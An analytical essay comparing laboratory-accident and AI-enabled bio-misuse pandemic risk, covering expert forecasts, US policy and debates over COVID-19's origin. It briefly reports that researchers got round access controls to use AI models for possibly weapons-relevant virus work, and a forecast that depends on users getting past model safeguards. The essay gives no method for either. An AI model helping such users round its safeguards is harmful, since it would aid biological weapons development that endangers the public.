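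Tabarrok, the economist who argues for inspecting laboratories, worries about both lab accidents and AI misuse. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) he calls a lab leak "plausible, though unproven" and says that AI "surely increases pandemic risks". He thinks AI improves on written laboratory instructions in the way that a tutor who helps solve each problem as it comes up improves on a manual. He also cites a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on five cases in which researchers used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Some of the work was military-linked research on viruses. Nobody knows whether these researchers meant to build weapons, though some had got round access controls and hidden sensitive parts of their work. The cases should also concern people who mainly fear accidents, because experiments that make a pathogen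 more dangerous can go wrong whatever the researchers intend.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled pandemics

The most detailed forecasts of AI bio-misuse come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match top virologists on a test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

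Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has given a similar figure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at "something like 1% to 2%", and expected it to rise a lot within a few years. He advised listeners not to rely on one person's estimate and cited the institute's study in support. The 1.5% in that study assumed an AI capability that most participants did not expect until after 2030. AI reached it within months, which makes the figure more relevant to the present than they intended. But the figure covers epidemics with any human cause, whether or not AI played a part.

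These numbers are not directly comparable with estimates for accidents. A risk of 1.5% a year adds up to about 14% over a decade, and Klotz's estimate for accidents with modified bird flu was about 5%. But Klotz's figure covers only pandemics and only 14 laboratories, whereas the institute's experts considered every way people might cause an epidemic, which can kill 100,000 people without becoming a pandemic. Some of their 14% may also be accidents, since Parry and colleagues' later survey on human-caused outbreaks counted accidents as well as attacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* also combines the two risks, because either an accidental or an intentional release would count.

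The estimates also rest on different evidence. People who estimate accident rates can start by counting laboratory infections. For example, *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, October 2026) discusses the death of a technician at a Siberian laboratory, apparently from plague. Sentinel, a forecasting group, put the chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months at 0.7%. Its forecasters could take into account that the authorities had isolated the technician's contacts and reported no further cases.

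Forecasters of AI-enabled attacks have no comparable event to start from. Righetti estimates that the annual risk from small-scale attackers reaches 1.0% with help from AI. He gets this figure by multiplying several uncertain quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, how many the police would stop and how often an attack would start an epidemic. For the most skilled group, people with doctorates in laboratory biology, he assumes that about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. His 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers who estimated the same quantities gave a median of 0.6%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers also had no record of AI-enabled attacks to check their estimates against.

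Accident estimates also depend on judgement once they go beyond counting infections, which is how Lipsitch and Fouchier could reach such different results from the same laboratory records. The figures for both risks show that neither is negligible, but they are too rough to establish which is larger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent work does not settle the ranking. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and forecasters what might cause an AI-driven disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and placed deliberate weaponisation of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. The question was not specific to biology, and 50 deaths is a low threshold for a pandemic. In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models, described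 in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These cover human-caused epidemics, but they count economic damage as an alternative to deaths, which makes them even harder to compare with accident estimates.

### How the US government treats both risks

The Trump administration says COVID-19 came from a laboratory and has also adopted policies against AI bio-misuse. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern" and paused it elsewhere until new rules were ready. The order also required officials to revise the rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which are meant to stop people from buying the parts of a dangerous virus.

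The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted the same measure to guard against the misuse of AI in biology. It called for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and for government evaluators to test advanced AI models for biological risks. At the United Nations that September, Trump blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments overseas and promised an international effort to enforce the treaty against biological weapons, using AI to verify that countries comply. He thus cited a supposed accident as a reason to act against deliberate weapons.

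US intelligence agencies name both dangers in their 2026 threat assessment but do not rank one above the other in the passages Axios quotes. They judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably still can make and use biological weapons. They also warn that advances in fields such as genome editing could lead to "novel biological threats" or to the unintentional release of pathogens.

The administration has been slow to carry out these policies. The rules on gain-of-function research arrived in July 2026, 14 months after the order. The administration had also cancelled a Biden-era order that would have required federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. It then missed its own deadline for a replacement, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026. At that point nobody in the United States was legally required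 to screen DNA orders, although Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had just introduced a bill to require it.

Screening would hinder an attacker whether or not they used AI. David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of what should be done about biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Someone can therefore support many of the measures against the misuse of AI in biology without thinking AI is the main danger.

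### Which combinations of beliefs people hold

The table sorts people by where they think COVID-19 probably came from and which future risk they think is larger.

| Likely origin | Accidents are the larger risk | AI bio-misuse is the larger risk | Concerned about both, no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-related accident | Ridley, in part: he ranks virology as a whole above rogue AI | No clear example | The Trump administration |
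| Natural zoonosis | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example |
| Undecided | No clear example | No clear example | Tabarrok |

Rees and Pinker lean towards an accidental origin for COVID-19, but they were arguing about biotechnology in general, not AI. Jha and Moulange are not included because their warnings do not depend on a view of how COVID-19 began.

Sam Altman of OpenAI might belong in the top row. Ridley quotes him as saying in 2023 that he did not want "another synthetic pathogen" to cause a pandemic, which suggests he thought COVID-19 was engineered. Altman has also called for AI regulation, but in the remarks Ridley quotes, he does not compare accidents with misuse.

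The row for natural zoonosis may be empty because people who favour that origin tend to rank natural outbreaks first. Nine in ten experts in the 2024 survey named natural outbreaks as the most likely source of the next pandemic.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people about both COVID-19's origin and AI bio-misuse, so it is unclear whether people who believe in a lab leak worry less about AI than others do.

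The nearest comparison comes from a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, in which the same groups of people made forecasts about both laboratory escapes and biological weapons. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results. Participants estimated how many events of each kind would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. For disputed cases such as COVID-19, the organisers allowed fractions, so an outbreak that a panel thought 30% likely to have come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 of an escape.

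| Expected events by 2050 with at least 1,000 deaths | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a laboratory | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Use of a biological weapon | 3.4 | 2 |

The experts expected about seven times as many attacks as escapes, and the superforecasters about three times as many. The expert group had only 14 members, eight of them graduate students. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, and its questions were about biological weapons in general, with or without AI.

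The experts' median forecast for attacks that kill at least 100,000 people was zero, and the superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks by 2050. Williams reports no matching forecast for laboratory escapes, so the two risks can be compared only at a threshold of 1,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed thousands of times that many people.

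## Whether those who warn about AI misuse have avoided the origins question

AI-bio advocates, the people and organisations who argue for measures against AI bio-misuse, warn about a human-caused pandemic that has not happened yet. Critics ask why they say so little about one that may have happened already. The charge of "avoiding" the origin of COVID-19 can mean several things:

- Silence: advocates say nothing about the origin.
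- Neutrality: they acknowledge the dispute but decline to take a side, because they would recommend the same policies either way.
- Neglect of accidents: they leave research-related accidents out of their account of future risk, whatever they think happened in Wuhan.

These need separate evidence. An organisation could never mention Wuhan and still work hard on laboratory safety.

### Silence

The accusation of silence comes mostly from online forums linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about engineered pandemics. In 2022 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum called the circumstantial evidence about the Wuhan Institute of Virology "pretty suspicious" and asked why people there didn't discuss it, given how much they feared engineered viruses leaking from laboratories. Someone who follows biological risk replied that effective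 altruists had no special ability to answer the question, and that neither origin would be very surprising, so learning the answer wouldn't change their views much. Another reply was that the virus probably hadn't come from a lab.

The reply about updating is Alexander's argument in brief, and it applies only to people who already thought a lab-caused pandemic fairly likely. More importantly, these are a few informal comments about biological risk in general, not AI. They show that one user noticed a silence about the origin and that a few others gave reasons for it. On LessWrong, a related forum, people did discuss the origin, and two of them argued over whether the probability of a lab leak was closer to 65% or 99%.

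The most thorough public argument also began on a blog popular with this community. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how Saar Wilf, a wealthy Israeli entrepreneur, offered to bet $100,000 on the conclusions of Rootclaim, his project for answering disputed questions with Bayes' theorem. Rootclaim had concluded that a lab leak was more likely. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the bet in the blog's comments, although the stake was a large part of his wealth.

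Wilf and Miller recruited two judges through the blog's discussion page and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. One had a doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology, and the other was an applied mathematician with experience in virology. The debate had three sessions, on the early spread of the virus, its genetics, and how to combine the evidence. In each session both sides argued for an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other.

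Much of the argument was about the Huanan market. Like Worobey, Miller put the chance of a coincidence at one in 10,000, based on the share of Wuhan residents who worked there. Wilf answered that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, and that several later outbreaks in China had also begun at markets, including one in Beijing that sold no suspect wildlife. Miller replied that contaminated frozen goods had caused the later outbreaks. Wilf also distrusted such extreme odds in general because they ignore the chance that the calculation is wrong.

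Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander, who had been close to 50–50 before watching, ended at 90–10 in favour of natural zoonosis. Wilf blamed the result on errors in the judges' calculations, but both judges had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and treated the calculations as a supplement. Two judges can't settle a scientific question, and a live debate may reward the better-prepared speaker. But the debate shows that people in these circles were willing to spend a lot of time and money on the origins question.

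Wilf and Miller were not advocates on biological risks from AI, however, so their debate is weak evidence of what professionals in that field do. The 2024 expert survey is better evidence, because an institute devoted to catastrophic risk ran it. John Halstead, who initiated both that survey and the superforecasters' study, appears to be the same John Halstead who co-wrote an October 2026 report on biological risks from AI for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. If so, someone who works on the misuse of AI in biology started two of the best-known attempts to measure opinion about COVID-19's origin.

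Security specialists have also discussed the origins question. Moodie and Evans (2021), in *The Origin of COVID-19 and Preventing the Next Pandemic*, described both theories for a national security readership and noted that most experts still favoured a natural origin. The charge of complete silence is therefore wrong. Many advocates may well raise the subject only rarely, but nobody has counted how often they do.

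### Declining to take a side

*Securing the Biotechnology Frontier* (Franz, 2025), a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that covers AI as well as laboratories, gives the clearest reason for neutrality. Anemone Franz, a German physician who has advised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that finding the origin "remains important", but that the possibility of a laboratory release exposes weaknesses in biosafety and biosecurity whether or not one occurred.

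This is a sound reason to improve laboratories. But Franz recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks earlier, and getting better at tracing engineered pathogens to their source. Screening hinders misuse, early detection limits the damage from any outbreak, and tracing might prevent another dispute like this one. None of them would make a laboratory accident much less likely. She also says the lab-leak debate has shifted attention to "engineered pandemics", although a virus that leaks from a laboratory may be natural.

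The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2023) makes a broader version of the argument. It lists early detection, prevention, preparedness, response and recovery as the pillars of biodefence, and calls them "the same regardless of origin". This is convincing once an outbreak has started, since patients need the same tests and vaccines wherever the virus came from. It is less convincing for prevention, because better laboratory containment and controls on the wildlife trade prevent different kinds of outbreak.

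Advocates who work only on the misuse of AI in biology have a better excuse for avoiding the origins question. They want companies to test AI models for dangerous capabilities and DNA suppliers to check their customers, and proof of a natural or lab origin would barely change the case for those measures. Organisations that claim to cover all of pandemic prevention don't have that excuse.

It is possible to stay neutral on the origin of COVID-19 and still call for action on laboratories. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* starts from the origins dispute and proposes an international institution to track every maximum-containment laboratory and oversee extremely high-risk research. It addresses accidental, reckless and malicious misuse of biology.

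Not every document that sounds neutral is neutral throughout. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report on AI and biotechnology, say that the debate between natural spillover and a research accident "persists". On the page before, they use COVID-19 as their main example of a natural threat and list it among diseases that came from animals. Many people contributed to the report, so this may just be a lapse in editing, but a reader who suspects a lab leak would still find a natural origin assumed without argument.

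Some critics say that avoiding the subject reduces public trust. An early version of this complaint is the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why did EA organizations fail at fighting to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic?*, whose writer thought a lab leak likely. The writer asks why anyone should trust the other analyses of organisations that study global catastrophes if they got laboratory research so wrong. A commenter compared this to distrusting doctors because some patients in their hospital die. The comparison is partly fair, because a bad outcome doesn't prove bad judgement, but it doesn't answer the worry about trust. That worry would exist even if the virus came from an animal, because some of the many Americans who believe in a lab origin may wonder why people who warn about AI-made viruses have nothing to say about it.

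Republicans and Democrats are so divided on the origin that an organisation that endorsed either theory could also lose the trust of many people it needs to persuade. It would probably lose the least trust by saying openly that the question is unresolved and explaining which of its proposals depend on the answer. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested how any of these approaches affects trust.

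### Neglect of accidents

The best-supported criticism comes from within the field. In August 2026 Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman wrote, in GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, that assessments of AI-related biological risk have "largely focused on intentional misuse" and on biosecurity measures to prevent it. They want more attention to biosafety, for three reasons:

- Laboratory accidents are a persistent and well-documented source of harm, in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes.
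- AI is making advanced biological work easier and drawing more people into it, which may raise the total number of accidents even if each experiment is no riskier than before.
- AI may spread this work to a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories. These people mean no harm, or their intentions are unclear, but they work outside the usual safety rules or at their edges.

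The last of these is the most specific to AI. A university can train its staff and inspect its own laboratories, but someone working alone with an AI system may have no safety officer and no duty to report a mishap. GovAI has four priority proposals:

- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological capabilities should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses that involve AI, building on existing reporting systems.
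- Insurers, investors and bodies that award research grants should take biosafety standards into account before they commit money.
- Self-driving laboratories, in which machines run experiments with little human involvement, should have containment standards and rules for when to stop an experiment so that people can review it.

Sudarshan and Hersman do not rank accidents above misuse. They describe laboratory accidents as frequent but usually minor, and misuse as rarer but often more severe. They say that biosafety is no substitute for measures aimed at the catastrophic AI-bio risks, but they also argue that the same measures often help prevent both accidents and misuse. For example, a laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous samples is less likely to lose one by accident and is harder to steal from.

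The access proposal would fill a gap in what AI companies do now. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five worrying cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved researchers who wanted help from its AI model Claude with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. The company concluded that it needs information about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate. Such checks might stop an impostor or a researcher from a hostile state's weapons programme. They would not stop a genuine scientist who works in a careless laboratory, but a biosafety requirement might.

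The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse*, published on 2 October 2026, makes a similar complaint, warning that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability while AI is expanding what biological researchers can do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued more broadly in an explainer on AI and biological risk that people can already cause biological harm without AI, and that attention to AI alone "may detract from existing, foundational biosecurity gaps". One of its examples is the rules on gain-of-function research, which at the time didn't clearly define which experiments were too risky. The same rules matter for AI because an AI-designed pathogen is only a prediction until someone makes it.

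How far is the criticism true? A small sample of AI-bio documents, which doesn't represent the whole field, suggests that accidents come up often:

- Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024), in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, an article in *Nature*, discuss tests in which scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory measured how well an OpenAI model could help with laboratory tasks. They describe the tests as one of a few efforts to address both biosafety and biosecurity issues. Pannu (2025) also named both kinds of risk when she advised Congress on AI.
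- CNAS (2024), a report from a Washington security think tank, warns that automated laboratories could suffer the failures of other complex automated systems. It adds that competition may lead companies and countries to put speed before safety, and considers the risk of costly accidents especially acute in China.
- NTI (2025), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, names both accidents and deliberate misuse as possible results of new technology.
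- CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* places AI in a landscape that already includes natural disease, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and allows that AI might add to biological threats unintentionally.
- Sherwood-Randall and colleagues review past accidents and say that the risk is growing as more countries build high-containment laboratories. They recommend biosafety rules for all laboratories, scaled to the risk of the work, and would make compliance a condition of federal research funding.

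The AI-bio advocates in this sample recognise accidents, but the amount of work they devote to preventing them varies, and many of their most detailed measures are designed to stop attackers. The Sherwood-Randall report has concrete proposals on accidents, but its overall strategy is to deter adversaries by making attacks less likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, has published a brief on AI model safeguards whose stated purpose is to reduce biological misuse. That focus is understandable because a company can refuse a suspicious request but can't inspect the user's laboratory. Accidental releases were on the agenda at the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 meeting, where several participants stressed that AI could help malicious people with biological knowledge and problem-solving. Others were more concerned about specialised tools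 that could extend what sophisticated actors can do.

Individual advocates' records also vary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch were estimating the risk of accidents in gain-of-function research years before chatbots became a concern. In 2014 Lipsitch also organised an open letter against the most dangerous experiments. Inglesby now calls for government review of powerful AI models. In The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, he worries that AI will make dangerous pathogens easier to create, "whether that then results in accidents or deliberate misuse". His center also wants governments to control AI that could help people recreate dangerous viruses or make new ones with pandemic potential. It defines the danger by what the AI makes possible, so the definition covers well-meaning researchers'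 mistakes as well as terrorism.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts more weight on attackers. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which he wrote for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has a chapter on adversaries and warns that the deliberate release of many viruses at once could threaten civilisation. But much of what he recommends, such as early detection and protective equipment, would also help after an accident.

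The oldest accusation of neglect is about what organisations did before the pandemic. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the moratorium in 2017. The writer of *Why did EA organizations fail at fighting to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic?* says that the big effective altruist organisations "were asleep" when this happened. The post takes the lowest of Lipsitch's estimates for modified flu, a 0.05% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker each year, and assumes 20 such workers in the world:

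20 × 0.05% = 1% per year

Commenters replied that Lipsitch had meant the figures as an illustration, and that they applied to a narrow class of flu experiments, not necessarily to the work in Wuhan. One said that many organisations had been concerned about gain-of-function research and tried to prevent harm from it.

In a similar argument on LessWrong, one commenter accused the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that has since closed, of losing interest in laboratory accidents after 2016 and treating risky research only as a source of dangerous information. That is too strong, because *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, written by two of the institute's researchers in 2017, included accidents in its risk estimate. The commenter also suggested that people find it easier to imagine someone causing harm on purpose than by mistake, which could explain some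 of the imbalance GovAI describes. Another participant had a simpler explanation for their own inattention. They had looked into gain-of-function research around 2014, saw that the government had stopped funding it, and concluded that the problem was under control. They did not notice when the moratorium ended three years later.
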